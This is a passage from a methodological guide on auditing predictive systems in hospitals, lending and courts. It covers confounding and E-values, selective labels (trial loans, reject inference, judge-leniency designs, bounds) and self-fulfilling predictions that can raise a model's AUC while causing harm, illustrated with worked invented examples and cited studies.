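*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) reports a study close to this plan. Kaiser Permanente introduced a warning system at its hospitals in stages, with nurses reviewing the alerts remotely before contacting rapid response teams. Researchers compared patients who reached the alert level at hospitals with the system to patients who reached the same level at hospitals still without it. After adjustment for age, illness and other recorded differences, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower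 with the system (interval 10% to 22%).

Writing the plan down helps most with deciding when follow-up starts. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 Korean ward patients who had triggered an alert. Patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours formed the AI-guided group, and the rest formed the usual-care group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second.

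No trial could assign patients this way, because the groups depend on what happened after the alert. A patient whose heart stops two hours after an alert, before anyone has responded, counts as usual care, so the guided group includes only patients who had no arrest before staff responded. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests among 1,409 guided patients and 31 among the other 1,497. If eight of those 31 patients had their arrest while a doctor was on the way, moving them to the guided group would erase the difference. Staff may also have responded first to the patients they thought they could save.

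The simplest remedy is to form the groups at the moment of the alert, as the Kaiser Permanente study did. An auditor who wants to know the effect of responding within 24 hours can count each patient under both policies, then stop counting her under a policy once her care departs from it. The patient whose heart stops after two hours then counts under both. This method removes some kinds of patients more than others, so the auditor has to give extra weight to the remaining patients who resemble those removed.

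These methods still assume that the records contain every important confounder. An auditor can test a method by applying it to a question that a randomised trial has already answered. If it gives the wrong answer there, the auditor has little reason to trust it on a new question.

### Outcomes the system could not have changed

An auditor can also look for hidden confounding with a negative control, an outcome that the system couldn't affect but that the suspected confounder could. RWJBarnabas's software sends no alerts for patients already in intensive care. If deaths among patients admitted directly to intensive care fell by as much as deaths on the wards, better staffing or healthier incoming patients would be a more likely explanation than the alerts. Patients who moved there from the wards would be a poor control, because the alerts may have changed who moved and how sick they were.

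In a school audit, marks from the year before the first warning work the same way. A label can't change marks a pupil has already earned, so a gap in earlier marks between pupils on either side of a threshold would suggest that the two groups aren't comparable.

Finding no change in intensive care deaths is weaker evidence against confounding than finding a change is evidence for it. There may be too few of these deaths to reveal a change, or the confounder may affect only the wards. If intensive care deaths do change, subtracting that change from the change in ward deaths corrects the estimate only if the confounder affects both equally. Suppose ward deaths fell by 14% and intensive care deaths by 5%. The alerts might then account for about 9 points of the fall, but an auditor would need a reason to think that the confounder, such as better staffing, had helped both kinds of patient equally.

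### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. A common version is the E-value, which describes a single confounder by two ratios. In the invented hospital at the start, severe illness was four times as common among patients with the tool (80% against 20%) and made death five times as likely. A confounder with ratios a and b can distort the measured risk ratio by at most a factor of

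ab / (a + b − 1)

For severity, the limit is 20 / 8 = 2.5. The crude risk ratio was 1.87 (16.8% divided by 9.0%) and the true one was 0.8, so the actual distortion was about 2.3.

The E-value is the size that both ratios would need to reach, if they were equal, to explain away the whole result. Setting a = b in the formula and solving gives

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

where R is the observed risk ratio, or 1 divided by it if the ratio is below 1. In the Kaiser Permanente study, the adjusted risk ratio was 0.84, so R = 1 / 0.84 = 1.19 and E = 1.19 + √(1.19 × 0.19) = 1.67. The same calculation for 0.90, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, gives 1.46.

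To explain away the 16% reduction, a hidden condition would have to be about 1.67 times as common among patients without the system and raise the risk of death by 67%. A condition weaker on both counts couldn't account for the whole reduction. These ratios apply after the researchers' adjustments, which included one for severity of illness. A gap that large between hospitals in the same group seems unlikely but possible, because records can miss much of what makes one patient sicker than another.

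The E-value doesn't show whether such a condition exists. The two ratios needn't be equal, so a condition that tripled the risk of death could be enough even if it were only 1.3 times as common among patients without the system. Several weaker confounders could together produce the same distortion.

A high E-value also does not protect against errors other than confounding, such as missing deaths or groups formed after the alert. In the Korean comparison of patients who did and didn't get a response, the adjusted risk ratio for cardiac arrest is 0.54, which gives an E-value of 3.1. That is nearly twice the E-value for the Kaiser Permanente study, but eight patients in the wrong group would be enough to produce the crude difference.

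## Outcomes that are never observed because of the decision

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Its records therefore have *selective labels*, meaning outcomes recorded only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Courts have the same problem, since they can't observe whether a defendant jailed until trial would have missed a court date if released. So do hospitals that learn of a heart attack only if a doctor orders the test for one.

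A lender's accounts show the loss when it approves somebody who defaults, but no record shows that an applicant it refused would have repaid. A lender that turns away thousands of good customers can therefore look very well run. More years of data don't help if the lender used the same rule throughout. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core problem as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

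### How little the lender's records settle

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600. Thirty of the 600 borrowers default, a rate of 5%. If the lender had approved everyone and all 400 refused applicants had repaid, the default rate would have been 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If all 400 had defaulted, it would have been 430 in 1,000, or 43%. The lender's records are consistent with any rate from 3% to 43%, and only new data or an assumption about the refused applicants can narrow that range.

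Many real lenders refuse a larger share of applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender. The records cover 390,644 applications and 53,367 issued loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default. Had LendingClub approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if none of the additional loans had defaulted, to 89%, if all of them had.

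The missing outcomes also make it hard to compare an old scoring model with a new one. Suppose the invented lender's new model would also approve 600 people, of whom 520 received loans under the old model and 80 did not. If 20 of the 520 defaulted, the new model's default rate could be anywhere from 3.3%, if none of the other 80 would have defaulted, to 16.7%, if all of them would have. The old model's rate was 5%, so the lender can't tell which model is better, even though it knows the outcomes for 87% of the people the new model would approve.

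### Lending to some refused applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to approve some of the people the rule would refuse. Suppose the lender picks 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random, lends to them on the usual terms, and 8 default. That 20% default rate suggests that about 80 of the 400 would have defaulted. Adding the 30 known defaults gives an estimated 110 defaults among all 1,000 applicants, or 11%.

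Forty loans leave a lot of sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the refused applicants' default rate runs from about 10% to 35%, which puts the overall rate between 7% and 17%. This range is still far narrower than 3% to 43%. Halving its width would take about 160 trial loans.

The trial also costs money. If the lender earns $500 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $3,000 on a default, the 40 loans bring in $16,000 and lose $24,000, for a net cost of $8,000. On these terms, lending breaks even at a default rate of 14.3%, so the lender was right to expect a loss on the refused group as a whole. But about 320 of the 400 would have repaid. Some of them probably belong to identifiable groups with default rates below 14.3%, which the lender could profitably approve if it knew which groups they were. Forty loans are too few to find them, because in a group of ten with one default,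 the interval would run from 2% to 40%.

The lender doesn't have to give every refused applicant the same chance of approval, provided it knows each applicant's chance. Suppose 250 of the 400 scored just below the cut-off and 150 scored far below it. The lender approves 30 from the first group, of whom 3 default, and 10 from the second, of whom 5 default. The estimate for all 400 is 10% of 250 plus 50% of 150, or 100 defaults. An analyst who pooled the 40 loans would again get 20% and expect only 80 defaults, because the lottery gave safer applicants a higher chance of approval.

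The lottery reveals nothing about the outcomes of applicants who had no chance of winning it. If the lender leaves out the 50 riskiest applicants, they could account for as many as 50 more defaults, which widens the range for the default rate among all applicants by 5 percentage points. Managers will often want to exclude these applicants, and doing so may be sensible, but the audit should then report results only for the applicants who could have been drawn.

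Some lenders could run such a trial continuously. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point to a line of research in which the decision-maker repeatedly chooses whose outcome to observe, weighing what it learns from a risky approval against the approval's cost. Lenders learn more slowly this way when defaults take a year or more to occur.

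### Filling the gap by assumption

Lenders that don't want to pay for trial loans usually estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the credit industry calls reject inference. The simplest version assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The table shows this method for the invented lender, using one recorded characteristic.

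| Credit record | Approved | Defaults | Default rate | Refused | Assumed defaults if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 15 | 3% | 100 | 3 |
| Poor | 100 | 15 | 15% | 300 | 45 |

The 48 assumed defaults and the 30 real ones give an overall default rate of 7.8%. The estimate from the 40 trial loans was 11%, and its interval only just includes 7.8%.

The assumption fails when the decision-makers knew something that isn't in the records. If loan officers interviewed applicants with poor records and approved only those with steady jobs, the 100 they approved were safer than the 300 they refused, and 15% is too low an estimate for the refused. The estimate can also be too high, because officers who are prejudiced against some applicants may refuse people who are safer than the ones they approve.

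Statistical correction can also fail when the records are complete. If a lender never lends to people without a credit history, it has no approved applicants to compare them with, and the predictions of a model trained on everybody else are guesses when applied to them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often can't handle selective labels, even when nothing relevant is missing from the records. It proposes using agreement between experts to fill some of the gaps. As Chen and colleagues describe the method, it assigns a bad outcome to cases that several decision-makers would consistently have rejected. This is reasonable if experts agree because the risk is obvious. If they agree because they share a prejudice or follow the same outdated guideline, the method adds their mistake to the data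 as if it were an observed outcome.

A better-informed version uses a refused applicant's record on other debts. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lists default on other credit products among the stand-ins that researchers commonly use for the missing outcome. However, a person may keep paying a small phone contract and still default on a large loan, and somebody refused by every lender may have no other debts to check. The paper also notes that applicants decide whether to accept a loan. Some turn down an approved loan, perhaps because a competitor offered better terms, and their outcomes are missing too.

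### Testing a stricter rule on a lenient judge's cases

Courts can hardly release defendants at random when judges consider them dangerous. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. A lenient judge may therefore release a defendant whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the court then learns how he behaves. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this variation among judges in a method called contraction, and tries it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

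In an invented court, Judge A is the most lenient. She hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail, meaning that they miss a court date or the police arrest them again. Judge B hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 120 fail. To find out whether an algorithm that releases 700 would do better than Judge B, the auditor goes through these steps:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom Judge A released, because the court knows what they did.
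2. Rank them by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest scores, which leaves 700, the same number that Judge B released.
4. Count the failures among those 700. If 90 of the 200 removed defendants had failed, 90 failures remain.
5. Compare 90 failures per 1,000 cases with Judge B's 120.

The apparent reduction of 30 failures, with no extra people jailed, comes from combining Judge A's decisions with the algorithm's. Judge A jails 100 people, and the algorithm then jails 200 more. Working alone, the algorithm might have released some of Judge A's 100. Suppose it would have jailed 60 of them and 240 of the other 900. It would then have released 660 people with known outcomes and 40 with unknown ones. If 80 of the 660 failed, the algorithm's total would be between 80 and 120 failures, and at worst it would only match Judge B. Rambachan and colleagues point out that, in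 general, this approach returns a single value from the range that the data allow.

The range is narrow if the lenient judge jails very few people, or if the algorithm would jail mostly the same people she does. An auditor should therefore report how many of her detainees the algorithm would have released. The method also can't test a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge, so it can help a court that is considering jailing people more selectively, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the court released nearly everyone.

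Lenders can use contraction if they hand applications to loan officers in turn. It won't work if the most experienced officer gets the difficult cases, because a low approval rate might reflect her applicants instead of her standards. In either setting, the auditor can check whether lenient and strict decision-makers received people with similar recorded characteristics, although the cases may still differ in ways that weren't recorded.

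### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

To estimate how all defendants would behave if released, an auditor would ideally find a judge who released everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, call such a judge "supremely lenient". If defendants were assigned to judges at random, the failure rate among this judge's defendants would be the rate for the whole population. Since no such judge exists, they estimate how failure rates vary with the leniency of real judges and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

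Here is an invented version with four judges who each hear 1,000 cases.

| Judge | Released | Failure rate among those released | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | 12% | 72 |
| D | 70% | 15% | 105 |
| E | 80% | 18% | 144 |
| F | 90% | 21% | 189 |

The failure rate rises by 3 points for each 10-point increase in the release rate, so extrapolating in a straight line gives a failure rate of 24% at a release rate of 100%. This implies that 51 of the 100 defendants Judge F jailed would have failed if released.

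Nobody observed those 51 failures, which are extrapolated from the straight line. If Judge F was good at spotting the most dangerous defendants and 80 of the 100 she jailed would have failed, the true rate is 26.9%. Her records limit the possible rate even without a line. She had 189 failures in 1,000 cases, and the 100 people she jailed could have added between 0 and 100 more, so the rate for all defendants lies between 18.9% and 28.9%, apart from sampling error. For a judge who released 98%, the range would be only two points wide, so extrapolation is much safer when some judges release nearly everyone.

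*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied the method to 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 73% of defendants. The paper estimates that if judges had released everyone, 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have missed court or been arrested for a new crime. The arrest part of this outcome also depends on where police make arrests, as in Liu and colleagues' point about policing.

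With these estimates, the researchers could compare White and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They built a risk-prediction algorithm that didn't use race and recommended releasing 73% of defendants. It recommended release for White defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Without this adjustment for potential misconduct, the gap was 10.4 points, so differences in potential misconduct explained only about a quarter of it.

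An auditor who had used only released defendants would have got an estimate 1.2 points lower than the corrected one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Selective labels had little effect on this comparison. They mattered more in the 2024 study, where an algorithm that corrected for them, and also removed racial disparities from its inputs, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than a conventional one. A possible reason is that errors affecting both groups alike partly cancel when the auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's, but remain when the auditor needs the rate itself, such as the default rate a lender should expect.

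### What these methods require of the judges

Besides random assignment, some methods need judges to decide in similar ways. This requirement matters most in leniency designs, which use differences between judges to estimate the effect of the decision itself, such as how jail affects a person's later employment. The auditor compares the outcomes of everyone assigned to a lenient judge with those of everyone assigned to a strict one, then divides the difference by the difference in the two judges' jailing rates. The usual version assumes monotonicity, meaning that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would release. The judges can differ in how strict they are, but they have to rank people in roughly the same order.

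*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of how this can go wrong when judges differ in accuracy. Judges decide whether people are liable for negligence, and of every 1,000 people, 600 were negligent and 400 careful. One judge gets 95% of cases right and finds 590 people liable, 20 of them wrongly. Another gets 55% right and finds 510 liable, 180 of them wrongly. A wrongful finding raises a careful person's chance of being negligent in future from 10% to 20%.

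For simplicity, suppose that being found liable has no effect on people who really were negligent. Of the 400 careful people, 42 become negligent after going before the accurate judge and 58 after going before the inaccurate one. The accurate judge found 80 more people liable, and 16 fewer became negligent. Dividing −16 by 80 suggests that a finding of liability lowers the chance of future negligence by 20 percentage points, when it actually raises that chance for some people and lowers it for no one.

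Extrapolation requires enough variation between judges to estimate the trend reliably, but it doesn't require monotonicity, as Arnold and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. Differences in judges' skill still scatter their failure rates around the line, but skill matters less as release rates approach 100%, because a judge who jails almost nobody has little opportunity to choose well or badly.

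Another way to get an exact answer from several judges is to divide the difference in their failures by the difference in their releases. For Judges E and F, this gives (189 − 144) / (900 − 800), or 45%. Chen and colleagues prove that such a formula gives the failure rate for all defendants when the lenient judge's greater readiness to release somebody is unrelated to any hidden risk that person poses. That is rarely believable, since the extra people a lenient judge releases tend to be riskier. In the invented court it is false, because Judge F's records rule out any rate above 28.9%. Chen and colleagues call the assumption overly strong, so they also derive bounds for cases where it fails.

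### Bounds when decision-makers saw more than the records

Reject inference assumes that refused and approved applicants with the same record are equally risky. The widest bounds assume nothing at all. Rambachan and colleagues work between these extremes by limiting how far the two groups can differ:

refused applicants' default rate = approved applicants' default rate + d

Both rates are for people with the same recorded characteristics. The auditor sets the lowest and highest believable values for d, which may vary by type of applicant.

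Suppose the invented lender's auditor believes that loan officers' interviews helped, but not enormously, and sets d between 0 and 10 percentage points. Then 3% to 13% of refused applicants with good credit records would default, and 15% to 25% of those with poor records, for a total of 48 to 88 defaults among the 400. Adding the 30 known defaults gives an overall rate of 7.8% to 11.8%, compared with 3% to 43% when the auditor assumes nothing.

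The auditor can also work backwards from a conclusion. Suppose the lender claims that its default rate would stay below 10% if it approved everyone. That is true only if fewer than 70 of the 400 refused applicants would default, and reject inference predicts 48. The extra 22 defaults correspond to a d of 5.5 points, so the refused applicants' actual default rate must be less than 5.5 points above the predicted rate. The trial loans put the difference at about 8 points, with a wide margin of error. This is similar to calculating an E-value, except that the auditor states the limit in terms of default rates, which a credit manager can argue about.

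Rambachan and colleagues did this kind of calculation with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden factors suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They worked out how much hidden factors would have to matter for this difference to disappear across all applications. They also found that the assumption about d considerably changed which applicants a credit score would treat as low-risk, so the choice of assumption could affect who gets a loan. Neither the bank's data nor LendingClub's show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the researchers in both studies couldn't check their limits against outcomes for those applicants.

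To set the limits, the auditor can use refused applicants' other debts to suggest a value for d, or differences between loan officers if the lender assigned applications to them at random. A small trial gives the most direct evidence. The auditor shouldn't try several limits and report the one that gives the most convenient range.

Data from before the decision existed can help too. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, studied how American doctors allocated Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. Records from before the drug came out show how often similar patients died without it. In their simplest example, doctors treat 50 of 100 patients, 90 of whom would die untreated. At most 10 of the 50 didn't need the drug, so at least 40 of the 90 who needed it received it. This holds whatever the doctors knew about their patients. In the Paxlovid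 data, Byun and colleagues found a racial disparity that unrecorded factors as strong as the important recorded ones couldn't explain.

A lender that recently tightened its rule has similar data, because under the old rule it lent to some people it would now refuse. Those loans are a good guide only if the economy and the mix of applicants have stayed much the same. The same problem arises with Paxlovid if a new variant of the virus changed the risk of dying.

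### Rare and severe errors

Hidden outcomes matter even more when an audit concerns a system's worst errors. Suppose a scoring model predicts that all 1,000 applicants will repay. It is wrong about the 30 borrowers who defaulted and possibly about some of the 400 refused applicants. If none of those 400 would have defaulted, the model's error rate is 3% across all applicants and 60% among the worst 5% of cases (30 of 50 people). If 20 of them would have defaulted, those rates rise to 5% and 100%.

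Conditional value-at-risk, a measure used by banks and insurers, is an average over the worst cases. Mansouri calculates the narrowest possible bounds on it when outcomes are missing, for any limit on how much the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases. If the limit is 2, the odds of default among refused applicants can be anywhere from half to twice the odds among similar approved applicants. If 50% of approved applicants of some type default, the rate among refused applicants of that type must then lie between 33% and 67%. A regulator could use these bounds to approve a model only if its worst-case result stays below an agreed level.

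Mansouri also works out that the missing outcomes most worth recovering are those that are very uncertain, would make a large difference to the worst cases, and are cheap to find out. To test this, Mansouri hid known LendingClub repayments and then recovered some of them. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes by this rule removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while recovering the same share at random removed 16%.

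This comparison understates the value of random recovery. Mansouri's calculation keeps the original limits for people whose outcomes are still hidden, whatever the recovered outcomes show. But a random sample represents those people too, which is why 40 trial loans could stand for 400 applicants. An auditor who trusts the limit can save money by choosing cases with Mansouri's rule, but a random sample is worth paying for if the limit is in doubt. The test shows that the rule picks useful cases, but it used borrowers whom LendingClub had approved, so it doesn't show what limit would be right for people the lender refused.

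### What each method costs and who pays

| Method | Main assumption | Cost to the auditor | Who else may pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random approvals | Everyone refused had a known chance of approval | Losses on trial loans, and sampling error | Borrowers who default |
| Reject inference | Refused people resemble approved people with the same record | Very little | Good applicants, if the assumption is too pessimistic |
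| Contraction | Decision-makers get similar cases, and one is lenient | Access to case records | Nobody new, since the releases have already happened |
| Extrapolation | Similar cases, and a trend that continues beyond the most lenient judge | Records from many judges | Nobody new |
| Bounds | The stated limit on hidden differences is right | An answer that may be too wide to act on | People who lose out while the question stays open |

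A trial loan is easier to defend than a trial that withholds something, because it gives people what they asked for, but it can still do harm. Eight of the 40 borrowers in the example ended up with a default on their credit record because the lender wanted information. The lender could reduce that harm by making the trial loans smaller or by not reporting those defaults to credit agencies, but borrowers who know about such terms may behave differently from ordinary customers. In bail decisions, the people most at risk from a random release are potential victims, who have no say in it, so a court has good reason to rely on differences between judges instead.

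Refusing to run a trial also harms people, mostly ones whom nobody counts. About 320 of the invented lender's refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender assumes they are less likely to repay than they are, it will keep refusing them and never collect the repayment data that would show the mistake.

An auditor can often start by calculating bounds from existing records, then collect new data if the range includes both good and bad results. The new data can be limited to people whose outcomes would change the decision. To compare its old and new scoring models, the hypothetical lender needs outcomes for only the 80 of its 400 refused applicants whom the new model would approve, and it could observe those outcomes by lending to all 80 once. The new model has fewer defaults than the old one if fewer than 10 of the 80 default, and the lender makes money on the trial if no more than 11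 do.

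## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

A lender has no repayment record for an applicant it refused. A hospital usually does learn whether a patient lived or died, but its prediction may have influenced the result. Suppose software warns that a patient is likely to die, and she survives. The warning may have been wrong, or it may have prompted the treatment that saved her. If the software gives another patient almost no chance of survival, doctors may stop treating him. If he then dies, the prediction has come true, but he might have lived with treatment. An auditor who has only the scores and the outcomes can't distinguish these possibilities.

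When people act on a prediction, they can make the predicted outcome more likely (a *self-fulfilling* prediction) or less likely (a *self-defeating* prediction). A hospital wants its warnings that a patient may die to be self-defeating, with staff acting on them to prevent the death.

### More deaths and a higher AUC

At a hypothetical hospital, doctors treat 200 patients with the same illness, 100 in each of two groups. With treatment, 40 patients survive in group A and 80 in group B. The hospital trains a model on these records and stops treating anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 50%. The model correctly predicts 40% for group A, so doctors stop treating patients in that group, and the group's survival rate falls to 10%.

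| | Deaths in group A | Deaths in group B | All deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 | 0.71 |
| After the model, only group B treated | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 110 | 0.85 |

The AUC here measures how reliably the model ranks patients who died above those who survived. For a model that gives only two different scores, with ties counting as half, it simplifies to

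AUC = ½ × (share of deaths in the high-risk group + share of survivors in the low-risk group)

The AUC is ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) = 0.71 before the model is used and ½ × (90/110 + 80/90) = 0.85 afterwards. Withholding treatment has widened the gap in death rates between the groups, so a patient's group now better predicts whether he will die. A routine accuracy report would record an improvement even though thirty more people have died.

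The hospital mistakenly took a 40% chance of survival as a reason to stop treatment. It needed to know how much difference treatment made, which was 30 percentage points in group A. It couldn't have learned this from its records, because they contained no untreated patients.

### Fewer deaths and a lower AUC

At a second invented hospital, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients normally die. A model flags the high-risk group, nurses respond to the alerts, and deaths in that group fall to 20. The model's AUC falls from ½ × (40/50 + 90/150) = 0.70 to ½ × (20/30 + 90/170) = 0.60.

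The alerts also look less reliable. An accuracy check counts flagged patients who survive as false alarms, and their number rises from 60 to 80. If the alerts harmed nobody, 20 of those 80 survived because of them. A manager who judged the tool by its accuracy might switch it off.

### When a harmful model keeps its accuracy

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients without losing accuracy. They call a model harmful if using it worsens the outcomes of a group of patients, and self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. Their proof assumes that

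- doctors previously treated everyone or no one
- the model sorts patients into two groups, and doctors now treat only one of them
- the proportion of patients in each group stays the same
- some patients in each group live and some die, both before and after deployment.

Under these conditions, treatment changes for only one group. The AUC rises if that group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls if they move closer. A rise can therefore be good or bad, depending on which group's treatment changed.

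| Change in treatment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors stop treating high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Doctors start treating high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Doctors stop treating low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors start treating low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |

The first row is the most worrying in practice. If a treatment works and doctors stop giving it to high-risk patients, the AUC always rises. In the second row, patients are harmed only if the treatment makes high-risk patients worse. This is less common because regulators generally approve treatments that help on average, though a treatment that helps on average can still hurt some groups.

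The conditions don't include the model's accuracy before deployment, so a hospital can't rule out this kind of harm by testing the model more thoroughly on old records, even records from other hospitals.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the result with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre gives radiotherapy only to the patients it expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats patients who don't benefit and withholds radiotherapy from those who would. In simulations, the researchers found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

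The table is harder to use for testing a real system. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a hospital adopts a model, and they sometimes overrule the model afterwards. If the mix of patients also changes, the AUC can move for reasons unrelated to the model. The result shows that a stable or rising AUC isn't evidence of safety, but a hospital will seldom meet the conditions closely enough to infer harm or benefit from the AUC alone.

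### Calibration, alarms and retraining

Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. This check would have revealed a change at both invented hospitals. In the first, 10% of group A survived when the model had predicted 40%. In the second, 20% of flagged patients died when the model had predicted 40%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their two-group setting, a model that is calibrated on both the old records and the data after deployment has not affected outcomes. Either doctors treated patients as before, or their changes to treatment made no difference. The result depends on each score belonging to only one kind of patient. If several kinds share a score, a model could save ten people and cause ten others to die while staying perfectly calibrated.

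Much of the advice on monitoring medical AI focuses on falling accuracy. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews ways to detect and correct this "degradation". *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice and equipment among its causes, and cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for surveillance after deployment. Monitoring accuracy can catch real faults, such as a new laboratory machine that reports results in different units. But an alarm based on the AUC would go off at the second invented hospital, where the model saved 20 people, and not at the first, where it caused 30 deaths.

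Retraining in response to such an alarm can make matters worse. If the first hospital retrains its model on the new records, it will predict a 10% chance of survival for group A patients. The model is now calibrated, with an AUC of 0.85, and doctors have even less reason to treat group A. Deaths stay at 110, but no accuracy check will detect a problem, because the checks compare predictions with outcomes under the harmful policy.

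At the second hospital, the retrained model learns that high-risk patients have a 20% chance of dying. If it sends alerts only above 30%, the alerts stop and deaths return to 40 in 100. The next round of retraining would restore the alerts, and this cycle could continue for years. When an accuracy alarm goes off, staff should therefore check what changed in patients' treatment before retraining the model.

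### Life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors' predictions can be self-fulfilling too. US hospitals admit more than 150,000 people a year after resuscitation from cardiac arrest (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025, *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*). Many arrive in a coma. If doctors see no chance that a patient will wake, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody finds out whether she would have recovered. A model trained on data that label every such death as a failure to recover will partly learn to predict which patients doctors expected not to wake.

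Doctors make some of these decisions early. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied patients at one American hospital. When doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome, they did so within 37 hours of the arrest in a quarter of cases, but half of the patients who recovered took at least 47 hours to wake. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that, in another group of patients, almost all deaths from brain injury followed withdrawal of care. Doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients in that group whose prognosis was still indeterminate.

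*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2,497 patients from the same hospital as Elmer and colleagues. The outcome was known for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Of the other 1,429, whose outcome was unknown, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support. The remaining 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have held back some treatments that could have helped them.

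For the patients with unknown outcomes, Shen and colleagues used guesses that Elmer and colleagues had collected from 38 international specialists. At least three specialists reviewed each case in a video meeting, then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges from zero to more than 50%.

The researchers trained a neural network on both kinds of patient. Training penalised predictions that were far from the actual outcome or, if that was unknown, from the average of the experts' guesses. The researchers could adjust the strength of the second penalty. They then tested the predictions for each kind of patient separately, always using a model that hadn't trained on the patient in question.

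The table compares three versions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery), so lower is better.

| Use of experts' guesses | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
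| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models had similar AUCs, so an auditor who looked only at that measure would miss how much their predictions differed. The model trained without the guesses gave many of the patients with unknown outcomes a far better chance of recovery than the experts did. The model that followed the experts most closely gave nearly everyone a low chance, including patients who recovered. Both models that used the guesses had Brier scores worse than 0.218, the score from giving every patient with a known outcome that group's average recovery rate of 68%. The guesses weren't the only cause, because the researchers had also made these two models give extra weight to known poor outcomes.

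Schoeffer and colleagues found similar disagreement when they compared ten ways of handling the unknown outcomes. These included leaving those patients out, assuming that none would have recovered, copying the outcome of the most similar known patient, and using the most optimistic expert's guess. On patients with known outcomes, the ten resulting models all had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927. Doctors often consider withdrawal when the chance of recovery is 1% or less. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 52% of the patients who had died after withdrawal had a predicted chance that low. For 323 patients, one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

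### What experts' guesses can replace

The guesses are more informative than assuming that every withdrawal was correct, and more useful than bounds, which Elmer and colleagues calculate as 26% and 86% for the share of patients with a good outcome. In the records that Shen and colleagues used, every expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or less for 518 of the 1,429 patients. Every expert put it above 1% for 225 patients, and they disagreed about whether it was above 1% for the other 686. An auditor could concentrate on these last two groups, where a wrong decision is most likely to have caused a death.

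Most of the estimates were still pessimistic. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 of the 1,431 cases Elmer and colleagues reviewed. If the experts are right, continuing treatment would have saved some of these patients, but far fewer than half.

The guesses can't show whether the experts are right. Shen and colleagues warn that a model can agree with the experts without its probabilities being correct. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in a field where doctors rarely find out what would have happened without a withdrawal. If they share the treating doctors' undue pessimism, a model that matches their guesses will repeat it.

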